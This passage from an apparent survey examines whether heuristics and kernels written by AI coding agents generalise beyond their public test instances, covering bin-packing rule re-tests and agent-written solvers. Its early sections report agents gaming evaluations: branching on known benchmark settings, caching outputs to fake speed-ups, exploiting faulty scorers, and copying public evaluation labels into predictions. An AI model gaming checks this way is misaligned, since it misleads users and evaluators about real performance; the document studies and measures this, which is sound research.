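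A search can't find a bug in code that no measured setting runs. In the table lookup task, Gemini wrote a second routine for another kind of arithmetic and got one constant wrong by 5 in about 8.6 billion. No measured setting ran that routine. GPT-5.5 used the right constant in the same task and was 27.2 times as fast as the starting kernel on the hidden setting. In the other case, Opus 4.7 wrote routines for 8, 16 and 32 dimensions and sent every other number to the routine for 32, which failed on the hidden value of 24. A scheduling program would make the same mistake if it had routines for 5, 10 and 20 machines and sent an instance with 15 machines to the 20-machine routine. The checker might then reject its schedule.

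A program can use an unsuitable strategy without detecting test instances. Gemini's bucket kernel gave each bucket a single worker, which is efficient when the points are spread evenly. In the hidden data, one bucket received about 38% of the points, so the other workers had to wait for that bucket's worker. Similarly, the ban on pairing two 4s in the packing example doesn't identify any instance, but it helps only if enough 6s follow.

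Saturation means there was nothing left to gain. On the hidden setting of the wave simulation, the starting kernel already ran at 97% of the hardware's limit, and the new one did too. In bin packing, the equivalent is the list 6, 6, 6, 6, for which every rule needs four bins.

The 30% is not a rate of gaming, because it includes the two harmless cases and leaves out four wins that passed the hidden test with a branch written for the hidden setting. The task description had revealed that setting by mistake.

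The grades involve judgement. A language model, Claude Fable 5, assigned them from a fixed list of criteria and had to cite the code or measurements behind each one, and Gallego reviewed the results. A second model then graded 21 cases without seeing the first grades and agreed on 15, a kappa of 0.62, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The two agreed on 18 when the choice was simply between gamed and benign. Unsuitable strategies were hardest to distinguish from harmless shortfalls, since some of the slowdowns were only a few per cent.

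Gallego ran each combination of task and model once, on one type of chip, and later repeated three of them. A kernel that had transferred did so again. The sumcheck search again produced a kernel that ran at about 0.89 times the starting speed on the hidden setting, this time because of a different piece of specialised code. The carry-less multiplication search found no improvement. Gallego concludes that the gap comes from the task and the selection pressure rather than from one lucky run. The sumcheck result supports this, but it is a single case.

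### Stored answers and faulty scorers

The audit found no lookup tables of finished answers, but agents have produced them elsewhere. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), coding agents wrote kernels for large language models. Some early versions of one kernel appeared to run more than 1,000 times as fast as the reference code. The test program kept its inputs at the same memory addresses in every repetition, so the agents had made the kernel save its first output and return it whenever the same address came up. The saved output was correct, so the kernel passed the correctness check.

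An implausible speed-up is a reason to look at the code, but it doesn't prove that the program recognises the test instances. Another kernel in the same project legitimately ran 1,101 times as fast as its reference. It picks the 2,048 highest-scoring entries from a list. If the list has no more than 2,048 entries, the kernel returns them all without computing a score, which is correct for any list that short.

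*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark built from existing programming problems, also records models that wrote the answers to test cases into their code. It detects this using hidden tests, language-model judges, checks for edited test files and human review.

In scheduling or routing, the equivalent is a table of published best solutions. A model might not need a file to copy from, because its training data may include well-known instances and their solutions. Albrecht, Frazzon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances* that a schedule better than any published one cannot come from memory.

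Agents also exploit faults in the scorer, which is a separate problem from recognising instances. Ishibashi and colleagues asked agents to pack 26 circles into a unit square while maximising the sum of their radii. The best human result is about 2.634. Without screening, programs written by the stronger of two models reached scores above ten billion. When a language model screened the programs, it flagged 7.8% of the stronger model's as exploits in one configuration and 16.6% in another, and none of the weaker model's. Each figure is an average over only two runs.

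Users of AlphaEvolve have run into the same problem. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with the system, one user describes a program that defined a new type of list and changed what its length meant. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* mentions checkers that tested a condition such as positivity only at separate points, so a solution could violate it between them.

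Hidden instances do not reveal exploits of this kind if the same scorer grades them, so the remedy is a stricter checker. A program that exploits the length check on public instances will also exploit it on hidden ones, and its gain will appear to transfer perfectly.

### Copied labels in machine-learning tasks

In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) built AgentPressureBench to measure how often agents take such shortcuts when they can see the answers. It consists of 34 machine-learning tasks adapted from public competitions, such as predicting house prices from tables, who wrote a text or the breed of a dog in a photograph. The agent receives training data and a public evaluation file that includes the correct labels, while a private evaluation set stays hidden.

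In each round, the agent edits the code and has it scored, then a simulated user reports the public score and demands a better one. This repeats until the score is perfect or the agent has completed 30 rounds. Chen and colleagues ran 13 agents three times on every task, for a total of 1,326 runs.

The study counts a run as exploitative if in at least one round the agent used the public labels as a shortcut, for instance by copying them into its predictions, instead of improving the method. The language model GPT-5 mini screened every round, and the stronger GPT-5.4 re-examined the flagged rounds. Four people then labelled a random sample of 216 rounds. GPT-5.4 agreed with the human majority on 197 of the 214 rounds compared, missing 15 exploits and wrongly flagging two rounds. These errors suggest that exploits are undercounted, although a single wrongly flagged round is enough to classify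 a whole run as exploitative.

In total, 403 runs (30%) were exploitative, spanning all 34 tasks and 12 of the 13 agents. (The paper's conclusion gives 462, but the separate rates for the GPT and Claude models fit 403 better.) The agent copied labels in 53% of the exploitative rounds and trained its model on them in 47%, and in some rounds it did both. GPT models mostly copied the labels, while Claude models mostly trained on them. In one handwriting task, Claude Opus 4.6 converted the public labels into predictions and scored a perfect 1.00 on the public set and 0.00 on the private one.

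More capable agents exploited more often. Chen and colleagues ranked the agents by best private score and by exploitation rate, then compared the two rankings. The rank correlation, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation, was 0.77 after five rounds and 0.72 after all 30. The correlation peaked at five rounds, so selecting that point slightly inflates the 0.77 figure.

Neither number measures the effect of capability alone. The 13 agents come from only four model families, and the Llama and DeepSeek models rarely exploited, so part of the correlation may reflect differences in how companies train their models. Agents that copied the labels early also soon reached a perfect public score, which ended the run and left them little chance to improve their private score. GPT-5.4, for example, exploited in 97% of its runs and ranked only slightly above the middle on private scores.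 This effect may have lowered the correlation after 30 rounds.

The 30% figure does not apply to packing or scheduling, because public instances of these problems usually come without solutions. An agent has nothing to copy unless someone leaves a file of best-known solutions in its workspace.

### Selection or intent?

Gallego argues that selection pressure alone produces the behaviour, without any intent. Nobody told the models to game the benchmark. The loop kept whatever scored higher, and neglecting the unmeasured settings did not lower the score. The best evidence is the carry-less multiplication kernel, because in ten rounds of written reasoning the model never mentioned the hidden mode in which its kernel would later fail.

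In other cases, the models' own explanations referred to the benchmark. Opus 4.7 described its branch for d = 2 as a fast path for "the benchmark case", and GPT-5.5 justified special code for particular grid sizes by writing that "the benchmark sizes are already known". A trial by Chen and colleagues, with a single file to edit, produced an even clearer example, which seems unlikely to be accidental. GPT-5.4 wrote a program that trains a proper classifier but, if the evaluation file has a column of labels, copies those instead.

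Selection explains why a branch survives, but not why a model wrote it. A random edit would rarely produce a test for the exact value that the benchmark uses. The models could write such a test because the prompt described how the score was calculated and the feedback listed the measured settings.

Targeting the benchmark is still not the same as meaning to deceive. Programmers routinely write fast code for the common case, and a model that announces its special case in plain words is hardly hiding it. In the trial run, the prompt even mentioned that the evaluation file contained the labels, and it did not forbid their use. (An explicit ban removed most of the copying in the main benchmark.)

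Whether the model introduced the defect deliberately makes no difference to someone who wants to reuse the program, but it matters when choosing a remedy. An instruction can stop a model from deliberately adding a branch for a special case, but it would probably not have prevented the register problem, which the model does not seem to have detected.

### When specialisation is legitimate

Albrecht and colleagues distinguish two jobs a coding agent can do in scheduling. It can produce a good schedule for one named instance and throw the code away, or it can write a solver that the user will run again on similar instances.

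When the goal is the schedule itself, as in searches for records on named benchmarks, fitting the instance is the aim, as it is when AlphaEvolve searches for mathematical constructions. On one such instance, the agent examined which machines could carry out which operations, found that every job passes through three separate stages, and built its search around them. Writing the machine numbers into the code would have done no harm. The schedule still has to be valid, so Albrecht and colleagues had an independent program check every one. Exploiting a faulty scorer is never legitimate, even when the only goal is to solve that instance.

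When the solver itself is the product, specialisation limits where it works well. Albrecht and colleagues think specialisation is the main reason their agents' solvers beat commercial ones, which have to work well on every kind of instance. Their solver for factories with transport robots is strong when the robots are the bottleneck and weaker when the machines are. This is not a problem for a factory that is always short of robots if its owner knows about the limitation, but it is a defect if the owner expects the solver to work in any factory.

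The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), which publishes tests that buyers use to compare processors, has a formal rule for such cases. Its rules encourage optimisations that help a wide range of programs. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* reports that SPEC attached a warning to more than 2,500 results obtained with an Intel compiler, the software that turns source code into machine instructions. SPEC ruled that the compiler had used prior knowledge of one test's code and data to make a change of "narrow applicability". According to TechSpot's *Intel appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests*, this mattered in practice because users were unlikely to see the same speeds in their own work.

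By this standard, branching on an instance's size or type is not a fault in itself. A scheduling program may reasonably try every order when there are eight jobs and switch to local search when there are eighty. In one Metal-ZK task, Opus 4.7 wrote separate code for each of a parameter's three possible values and tuned all three equally. Its kernel was still 6% faster than the starting kernel on the hidden setting. The sumcheck kernel also had a branch for each case, but the search had improved only the branch that was measured.

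Luo and colleagues banned stored outputs after discovering them. They still allow a cache if it would also work in real use, but the agent must report the speed with and without it. One of their final kernels is harder to judge. It uses different routines for one token (a unit of text), two tokens, and more than two, which matches the three groups in the contest's workloads: one, two, and six to eight tokens. The hardware may favour a different routine at each of these sizes, or the agents may have fitted the boundaries to the contest. Timing the kernel on three to five tokens, which the contest does not include, would help settle the question.

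## Do heuristics evolved on a few instances hold up on large collections?

Researchers have re-tested AI-written heuristics most often on online bin packing. The best-known evolved rules still beat best fit on new lists that resemble the ones used in the search. On other kinds of list, most of these rules do worse than best fit, and one uses more than twice the minimum number of bins on average.

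### Replacing best fit with a scoring function

Best fit, the starting program in the earlier example with 4s and 6s, puts each item in the fullest bin with room for it. First fit, which is even simpler, goes through the bins in order and uses the first one with enough room.

Either rule can be written as a scoring function that takes the size of the new item and the space left in each bin, and returns a score for every bin. A fixed skeleton program then puts the item in the bin with the highest score, choosing the earliest if there is a tie. Giving every bin the same score produces first fit, and using minus the space left as the score produces best fit. In FunSearch and a later system, Evolution of Heuristics (EoH), the language model rewrites this scoring function.

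Papers on this problem usually report excess bins, the percentage by which a rule's bin count exceeds a lower bound for any packing. An online rule usually can't reach this bound because it has to place each item without seeing the later ones.

### What FunSearch and EoH reported

Romera-Paredes and colleagues searched for rules for two kinds of list. The first search used 20 lists of 120 items, with whole-number sizes spread evenly from 20 to 100 and bins of capacity 150. These are the parameters of OR1, the first of four bin-packing sets in the OR-Library, a public collection. The second search used five lists of 5,000 items and bins of capacity 100. The item sizes followed a Weibull distribution, which here is roughly bell-shaped, with a mean near 40 and most values between 20 and 65.

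They then tested one rule on OR1 to OR4, which have progressively longer lists, and another on Weibull lists of three lengths. The table gives the excess bins.

| Test set | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR2 | 6.45% | 6.06% | 4.19% |
| OR3 | 5.74% | 5.37% | 3.11% |
| OR4 | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
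| Weibull, 10,000 items | 4.20% | 3.90% | 0.32% |
| Weibull, 100,000 items | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

*Evolution of Heuristics* (2024) introduced EoH, in which the model writes each rule in words as well as in code. The search also used five Weibull lists of 5,000 items. With GPT-3.5-turbo, it took about 2,000 queries, compared with around a million for FunSearch. On lists of 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 items, the final rule had excesses of 2.24%, 0.80% and 0.61%, while best fit stayed between 4% and 5%. The paper also tested bins of capacity 500 and described the rule's performance outside the search distribution as excellent.

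Longer lists are a weak test of these rules, however. At an average size of 40, a list of 5,000 items needs about 2,010 bins of capacity 100, so FunSearch's excess of 0.68% is about 14 bins. The excess is about 13 bins for 10,000 items and about 12 for 100,000. The rule seems to leave a roughly fixed number of bins badly filled, however long the list is, while best fit's excess grows from about 80 bins to more than 1,500. The evolved rule therefore looks better on longer lists. Even so, *POETS* (2026), which uses the small model Qwen3-8B, again searches on Weibull lists of 5,000 items and counts lists of 10,000 as out-of-distribution.

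The EoH paper shows why relying on the public score is risky. It compares the full system with simpler versions that use fewer kinds of prompt. Two of these versions produced rules with excesses of 0.99% and 0.97% on the kind of list used in the search. With 5,000 items and bins of capacity 500, the first rule's excess was 55% and the second's was 1.4%. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the search scores.

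### Inside an evolved rule

FunSearch's rule for the OR lists is short enough to read and depends only on how much space an item would leave in a bin.

| Space left after adding the item | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 |
| 6 or 7 | 1 |
| 8 to 21 | 0.90 to 0.98 |
| More than 21 | 0.99 |

Suppose an item of size 45 arrives when one bin has 60 units left and another has 80. Best fit chooses the first bin and leaves a gap of 15 units. No item is smaller than 20, so nothing can fill that gap. The evolved rule scores the first bin 0.97 and the second 0.99, so the item goes into the second and leaves 35 units. The first bin remains available for an item between 53 and 60, which would fit tightly.

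*An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) works out how the rule behaves on the lists it was evolved for. If an item would leave at most 7 units in some bin, the rule puts it in one of the tightest such bins. Otherwise, it puts the item in the first bin that would have more than 21 units left. It never chooses a bin that would have 8 to 21 units left, because an empty bin always scores higher. Bins hold 150 units and no item is larger than 100, so an empty bin would have at least 50 left and score 0.99. The separate scores between 0.90 and 0.98 therefore have no effect.

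Both thresholds depend on the public instances. The upper threshold works because the smallest item has size 20, and whether an empty bin is always available as an alternative depends on the capacity and the largest item. If every item had size 10, the rule would stop filling a bin after 12 items, because a thirteenth would leave 20 units of free space. Best fit would put 15 items in each bin, so the evolved rule would use 25% more bins.

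It also relies on the list being long, because the spaces it keeps open are wasted if no suitable item comes. In tests on 1,000 random lists, Herrmann and Pallez found that best fit did better on average when the list had fewer than 90 items.

FunSearch's Weibull rule works in a similar way, though this is hard to see from its code. It combines powers of the item size and the remaining space, then subtracts the previous bin's score from each bin's score. Herrmann and Pallez could not predict its behaviour from the formula and had to compare its choices, item by item, with those of worst fit, which uses the emptiest open bin. Roughly, the Weibull rule fills a bin exactly if it can. If not, it uses the emptiest bin as long as more than about 20 units would remain, and otherwise it opens a new one. The number 20 does not appear in the code, and only about 8% of the items in this distribution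 are smaller than 20 units.

### Twelve benchmark sets

Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) ran the first broad re-test in *Beyond the Hype*. They compared five published rules, three from FunSearch and two from the EoH paper, with five classical ones, including first fit and best fit. They used 6,064 lists of items in 12 sets, with bin capacities from 50 to 1.5 million. Many of the sets came from research on offline packing, where the program sees all the items in advance, so Sim and colleagues shuffled those lists to suit online rules.

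They measured the average excess over a lower bound, Falkenauer fitness, and the share of lists on which a rule used the fewest bins of the ten rules, counting ties as wins. Falkenauer fitness scores a packing with some nearly full bins higher than one with the same load spread evenly.

Best fit had the lowest average excess on 10 of the 12 sets and the best overall ranking. In the median set it won 92% of the lists, compared with 50% for the best evolved rule on this measure and 18% for first fit. The Falkenauer results showed the same pattern as the average excess. FunSearch's Weibull rule had the highest average excess on every set and won only one of the 6,064 lists. Its overall excess was about 113%, compared with 5.85% for best fit.

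Evolved rules beat best fit on the two sets whose bins were most like those in the searches. On the set with capacities of 100 to 150, the winner was a second FunSearch rule for the OR lists, which came only eighth overall. On the other set, which had lists of a million Weibull items and bins of capacity 100, a rule from a code-only version of EoH won. FunSearch's Weibull rule came last on that set, even though its search had also used Weibull items, with different parameters.

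FunSearch's first OR rule, the one in the table of scores, ranked second overall and came close to best fit on most sets. This may be weak evidence about the quality of its strategy. With a capacity of 100,000, an item will rarely leave 21 units or fewer, so the rule nearly always chooses the first bin with enough room, as first fit does. Its thresholds therefore almost never matter, whereas the Weibull rule's formula still affects every choice.

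The overall ranking depends on which sets Sim and colleagues chose and on giving each set equal weight. The 12 sets are not a sample of what warehouses or data centres pack, and five rules from two projects are a small sample of evolved heuristics. But the losses on individual sets don't depend on the weighting and are too large to attribute to chance.

### Changing one property at a time

A broad benchmark changes list length, capacity and item sizes together. *EoH-S* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on evolving sets of complementary rules, provides a more controlled comparison by re-scoring published rules on Weibull lists of different lengths and capacities.

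| Items | Capacity | Best fit | FunSearch, Weibull rule | EoH rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200–500 | 100 | 6.27% | 25.10% | 12.16% |
| 1,000–2,000 | 100 | 3.72% | 13.26% | 7.50% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 2.20% | 8.27% | 1.90% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 1.24% | 61.69% | 1.24% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 1.54% | 1.20% | 0.41% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.50% | 12.11% | 0.42% |

With 1,000 items and a capacity of 500, about 81 bins are enough. Best fit and the EoH rule each use one more, and the FunSearch rule uses about 50 more. The EoH rule works well with larger bins even though it came from the same kind of search as the FunSearch rule, so a narrow public set does not always produce a rule that performs poorly on them.

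The results for capacity 100 are harder to interpret. The FunSearch rule's excess was 13.26% on lists of 1,000 to 2,000 items, but the original EoH paper reported 3.78% for the same rule on lists of 1,000. List length cannot explain this gap. Liu and colleagues say the published rules came from Weibull lists with "slightly different distributions", so different item sizes probably explain part of it.

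A capacity of 500 also seems to mean different things in the two papers. In the EoH paper, best fit's excess hardly changes between capacities of 100 and 500, which suggests that the items grew with the bins. In the later paper, the items apparently stayed the same size, so each bin holds about 12 instead of two or three. This much bigger change may explain why the FunSearch rule's excess for 1,000 items rose to 61.69% in the later paper but only 6.75% in the EoH paper.

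*RAISE* had GPT-5-mini write new EoH rules using five Weibull lists, then tested on five other distributions in 12 combinations of list length and bin capacity. Averaged over the distributions, the EoH rule was worse than best fit in all 12 combinations. With 5,000 items and a capacity of 200, its excess was 4.78%, compared with 1.95% for best fit. On lognormal lists, which have many small items and a few large ones, it beat best fit, 1.32% to 1.91%.

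The same study found no such collapse in scheduling. EoH used five small job-shop instances to evolve a rule for choosing the next job on a machine. In tests with other distributions of processing times, and up to twice as many machines, the evolved rule's schedules were still about 10% shorter than those from the best of three classical rules. The classical rules are simple, such as doing the shortest job first, and are probably easier to beat than best fit. Still, this result is a reason not to assume that every problem behaves like bin packing.

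### A tie on 94,500 lists

In *LLM-Driven Instance-Specific Heuristic Generation and Selection*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the largest re-test by number of lists, with 94,500 test lists, 30 for each of 3,150 kinds. They defined each kind by the number of items, the shape of the size distribution, the order of arrival (random or sorted by size), the capacity, and the average item size as a share of the capacity.

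The EoH rule used an average of 1,383.68 bins, an excess of 10.93%, and best fit used 1,383.78, an excess of 10.94%. Zhang and colleagues contrast this tie with the original paper's success on five lists, but they scored a new rule, from a search with the model DeepSeek-V3 and 800 queries. They report that the search arrived at logic similar to best fit. We can therefore learn little from this result about how the published EoH rule would do on this larger collection.

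This result suggests that searches for a single all-purpose rule tend to end up near best fit. Liu and colleagues obtained a similar result when they re-ran EoH and FunSearch on 128 Weibull lists of 200 to 2,000 items. The new rules' average excess was within about 0.2 percentage points of best fit's on all nine sets. Using more varied public instances thus removed the large losses, but also most of the gain.

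In the 94,500-list test, Zhang and colleagues also evolved a separate rule for each kind of list, which reduced the average excess to 4.67%. They conclude that a single heuristic can hardly do better than best fit on such a varied collection. That may be too strong, because a single program could check the capacity or the number of items and switch between strategies. The search did not find such a program in 800 queries.

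### Fresh lists of the same kind

The gains hold up well on fresh instances from the same source, so none of these failures is overfitting in the narrow sense. Sim and colleagues tested the published rules on Weibull lists with the original parameters. With 5,000 items, best fit had an excess of 4.14%, the FunSearch rule 0.69% and the EoH rule 0.75%, almost the same as in the original papers. Herrmann and Pallez ran FunSearch's first OR rule on 1,000 random lists of 500 items and found that it used about 2% fewer bins than best fit, which is consistent with the gains on OR1 to OR4.

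One reason is that even five Weibull lists contain a lot of evidence. Together they hold 25,000 items and need about 10,000 bins, so a lead of 3.3 percentage points over best fit amounts to about 330 bins. Selection by luck is unlikely to produce a lead that large, because each list averages over thousands of decisions, which keeps the deviation s small in the earlier formula for selection inflation. But more lists of the same kind would not have protected the rules against a change in capacity or size distribution.

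Sim and colleagues used an automatic tuner to choose new constants for the evolved rules, scoring them on five fresh lists from each rule's original source. The Weibull rules' performance barely changed after tuning, and the FunSearch rule went from 0.69% to 0.71% on lists of 5,000 items. But FunSearch's first OR rule performed much worse.

| Test set | Best fit | OR rule as published | OR rule after tuning |
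|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 | 5.81% | 5.30% | 5.71% |
| OR2 | 6.06% | 4.19% | 6.06% |
| OR3 | 5.37% | 3.11% | 5.54% |
| OR4 | 4.94% | 2.47% | 5.16% |

If the tuning lists had 120 items, like those in FunSearch's own search, five of them needed only about 240 bins in total. One bin would then change the score by 0.4 points, nearly as much as the published rule's lead over best fit on OR1, so the scores would hardly distinguish good thresholds from lucky ones. Over-tuning is a plausible explanation, though the tuner may also have failed to find thresholds as good as the originals within its 5,000 evaluations.

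Sim and colleagues also rearranged items with sizes from 20 to 100, the range in FunSearch's OR search, so that one particular rule beat all the others on each list. FunSearch's second OR rule, which ranked eighth on the benchmark sets, ranked first on these lists. It was within 1% of the winner on 28% of the lists it did not win, compared with 12% for best fit. These lists are unusual by construction, but the reversal is further evidence that the rules carry over only within a range of item sizes.

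### When a specialist rule is worth having

If future lists will resemble the public ones, poor results on other kinds of list don't matter much. A plant that packs 100,000 Weibull-sized items into bins of capacity 100 would save about 1,500 bins out of 41,700 by using FunSearch's rule instead of best fit. Sim and colleagues accept a trade-off between specialist and generalist heuristics, and ask researchers to measure it and weigh it against the cost of the search. For FunSearch they cite an estimate of $800 to $1,400 per experiment. EoH needs far fewer queries, so price is a weaker objection now than it was for FunSearch.

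The risk of using the rule on the wrong lists is more serious. FunSearch's Weibull rule gains 3.3 points over best fit on the kind of list it was evolved on, but loses about 60 on lists of 1,000 items with a capacity of 500. If each list counts equally, the rule is worth using only if fewer than about one list in 20 is of the second kind. The EoH rule looks much less risky, as it did no worse than best fit on any of Liu and colleagues' sets with capacities of 200 or 500. A user can also limit the risk by checking whether the capacity, range of item sizes and expected list length match those the rule was evolved on, and using best fit if they don't.

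Such a user may not need the evolved code. Herrmann and Pallez reduced the common strategy to a rule with two thresholds, a and b. If an item would leave at most a units free in some bin, it goes into the tightest one. Otherwise it goes into a bin that would have at least b units left, chosen by first fit, best fit or worst fit, or into a new bin if there is none.

On the OR distribution, with a = 5 and b = 24, the first-fit version used 0.71% fewer bins on average than FunSearch's rule. On the Weibull distribution, with a = 1 and b = 21, the worst-fit version used 0.12% fewer than FunSearch's rule and 0.15% fewer than EoH's, margins small enough to count as ties. Herrmann and Pallez chose the best thresholds for each distribution from their test results, which slightly favours the simple rule. But several neighbouring pairs of thresholds did about as well, so the rule's performance does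 not depend on one lucky choice.

The two-threshold rule is also specialised. It needs long lists with few small items, and new thresholds for each distribution. Its advantages are that tuning takes minutes on a laptop and users can tell when it will fail. The evolved rules had shown that a better rule than best fit existed, and Herrmann and Pallez acknowledge that knowing this helped them find the two-threshold rule.

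### Rules from newer models

None of these re-tests of classic bin packing covers a rule written by a 2026 model, so the size of the losses may be out of date. FunSearch used Codey, a code-writing model from Google's PaLM 2 family, and the most recent model in the re-tests is GPT-5-mini, from 2025. A stronger model might write a rule that adjusts its thresholds to the capacity and the items seen so far, but this wouldn't improve its score if every public list had the same capacity and distribution.

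The closest evidence from a 2026 model is in *Robustness Starts with the Objective* (Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues, 2026). They had Claude Opus 5 write rules for placing virtual machines on servers, a form of online packing in which each item takes up both processor capacity and memory. The baseline, a two-resource relative of best fit, puts each virtual machine on the server it would fill most. They tested the rules on held-out workloads from the same Azure cloud records. Rules from a search that scored average performance used about 7.5% fewer servers than the baseline. When the search instead scored the worst 5% of comparisons with the baseline, the reduction was 8.5%.

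Another of their tasks, admitting requests to a batch of limited capacity on a graphics processor, again shows that list length matters. The model wrote rules that turn away low-value requests to save room for better ones. The search used two days of records, and the test used five later days. Scored by average performance, the rules gained about 30% over accepting requests in order of arrival, but they did worse on 7.5% of the request streams. Most of those streams were short and ended before the better requests arrived. FunSearch's packing rules have the same weakness on short lists.

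Karimi and colleagues leave performance under distribution shift to future work. Their results confirm that rules written by a current model can keep their gains on new workloads from the same source, but nobody has yet run those rules on a collection as varied as the 12 benchmark sets.

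## What happens when solvers written by coding agents meet held-out instances?

The re-tested bin-packing rules were single scoring functions inside a fixed program, and nearly all came from models released before 2026. Lv and colleagues let four coding agents, running 2026 models, rewrite entire solvers for five problems. On held-out instances, every improved solver still scored better than its starting version. But the agents' ranking differed from the public one on four of the five problems, and on two of them the agent with the best public score came last.

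### Keeping the held-out instances out of reach

The four agents were Codex with the model GPT-6-Astra, Kimi-code with KIMI-K3, Zcode with GLM-5.3, and DeepSeek Harness with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each worked in its own account on a server, where file permissions confined it to one folder. The folder held the problem description, the public instances, a checker, a scoring command and, in the main experiment, an existing solver to improve. The held-out instances, their results and the other agents' work were outside the folder. For one flow-shop task, Lv and colleagues' instructions also banned stored solutions and strategies chosen instance by instance, and warned that the finished solver had to handle unseen instances.

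Each agent's final version was the one that looked best on the public instances. The researchers then froze its code, settings and build commands, and a separate evaluator ran it on the held-out instances. Nobody used those results to pick or tune a version. However, the held-out files come from published collections, so some may have been in the models' training data.

Two of the problems are classical. The other three come from the ROADEF/EURO Challenge, a contest in which companies set their own planning problems. The 2018 problem, from a glassmaker, was to plan how to cut items out of glass plates with defects. The 2020 problem, from the French grid operator, was to schedule maintenance, and the 2022 problem, from Renault, was to plan how to load parts onto trucks.

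| Problem | Public instances | Held-out instances | Time limit per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow shop | 60, with 100 or 200 jobs | 180, with 300 to 800 jobs | 1–6 minutes public, 6–48 held-out |
| Travelling salesman | 33, with 5,087 to 19,402 cities | 21, with 21,215 to 47,608 cities | 15 or 20 minutes public, 60 held-out |
| Glass cutting | 15 | 15 | 15 minutes public, 60 held-out |
| Grid maintenance | 15 | 15 | 15 minutes for both |
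| Truck loading | 50 | 105 | 15 or 25 minutes for both |

The final scores average ten runs per instance on the classical problems and three on the industrial ones. Scoring one travelling-salesman solver on all the public instances, which are the smaller ones, takes about 95 hours of processor time. That is a practical reason to develop on small instances and test on large ones, but it also means that the two sets differ systematically in size.

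Each agent developed only one solver per problem, so the repeated runs measure how much that solver's results vary, but not how much a second attempt by the same agent would have differed. The models also ran at different reasoning-effort settings, with GPT-6-Astra on medium and GLM-5.3 on maximum. The results therefore compare individual programs and are not a reliable ranking of the models.

### Public and held-out results

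The table shows the results for improving an existing solver. Lower is better in every row except the count of valid runs. Codex was not tested on the industrial problems.

| Problem and measure | Instances | Starting solver | Codex | Kimi-code | Zcode | DeepSeek Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow shop, mean gap | Public | 3.00% | 1.30% | 1.13% | 0.98% | 1.66% |
| | Held-out | 2.05% | 0.53% | 0.69% | 0.45% | 1.08% |
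| Travelling salesman, mean gap | Public | 0.3708% | 0.0035% | 0.0060% | 0.0084% | 0.0048% |
| | Held-out | 2.2405% | 0.0734% | 0.0144% | 0.0511% | 0.0203% |
| Glass cutting, glass wasted | Public | 5.96% | – | 5.92% | 5.86% | 5.92% |
| | Held-out | 5.34% | – | 5.19% | 5.32% | 5.30% |
| Grid maintenance, valid runs out of 45 | Public | 39 | – | 44 | 45 | 45 |
| | Held-out | 24 | – | 27 | 38 | 34 |
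| Truck loading, mean gap | Public | 1.04% | – | 0.08% | 0.91% | 0.83% |
| | Held-out | 0.42% | – | −0.29% | 0.27% | 0.21% |

The truck-loading gaps cover only the instances where every solver in the study always returned a valid plan. These were 47 of the 50 public instances and 83 of the 105 held-out ones.

The solver with the best public score also performed best on the held-out instances for flow shop and truck loading, but not for the other three problems.

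### The travelling-salesman reversal

The starting solver for this problem is a genetic algorithm. It keeps a population of tours and builds new ones by combining the connections of two parents, a step known as edge assembly crossover (EAX). All four agents kept that core but changed the population size, the timing of the search phases, how the first tours are built and how tours are locally improved.

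Codex had the lowest public gap of the four and the highest held-out gap, which was about 21 times its public gap. Both gaps are small in practice, since even the held-out gap of 0.0734% is only about seven kilometres on a 10,000-kilometre tour. Codex did much better than the starting solver, whose held-out gap of 2.24% would be 224 kilometres.

The baseline was weak, however. Lv and colleagues also ran the starting solver with a population of 100 tours instead of 300 and changed nothing else. Every agent beat this version on the public instances, where its gap was 0.0217%, but none did on the held-out ones, where its gap was 0.0143%. Kimi-code came closest with 0.0144%, effectively a tie. Changing one setting therefore matched or beat the held-out results of searches that had taken months of processor time.

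A large population preserves more variety, which helps if the solver has time to exploit it. With 300 tours, the solver matched the best-known tour in 140 of 330 public runs, compared with 82 for the smaller population. Its gap was only 0.015% on the smallest held-out instance but above 7% on the two largest, probably because the hour ran out long before so many tours had converged.

Codex's solver seems to have a milder form of the same weakness. Its gaps on the two largest held-out instances, with 43,748 and 47,608 cities, were 0.36% and 0.86%, which together make up 79% of the sum of its gaps on all 21 instances. Without these two, its average gap falls to 0.017%, still about twice the 0.0085% that the solver with 100 tours reached on the same 19 instances.

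The two largest instances don't explain everything, because Codex also lost its lead on the nine smallest held-out instances, which have at most 28,534 cities. Its average gap there was about 0.0065%, against 0.0053% for the solver with 100 tours. On the public instances, which are not much smaller, its gap had been a sixth of the other solver's. The longer time limit may be the reason. On the public instances, the solver with 100 tours had an average gap of 0.0217%, but the average of its best run on each instance was 0.0013%, so a minority of bad runs must account for most of its gap. If the agents gained mainly by preventing bad runs within 15 or 20 minutes, an hour of search may have prevented many of them anyway.

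These results don't measure selection inflation, because the held-out instances were also larger, had longer time limits and came from a different mix of sources. Chip-design data supplied 18 of the 21 held-out instances, compared with 14 of the 33 public ones. Codex's public lead over the other agents was a few thousandths of a percentage point and could easily be partly luck. But luck in selection would not by itself concentrate the losses on the largest instances, so distribution shift looks like the main cause. Running the solvers on new instances of 5,000 to 20,000 cities, with the original time limits, would show how much of the public lead was real.

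Letting the agents edit anything does not seem to have made their solvers transfer worse to held-out instances. OpenEvolve, the fixed evolutionary procedure, used the same model as DeepSeek Harness, and the gap grew a little more than fourfold for both. It rose from 0.0093% to 0.0412% for OpenEvolve and from 0.0048% to 0.0203% for DeepSeek Harness.

### Flow-shop gains that carried over

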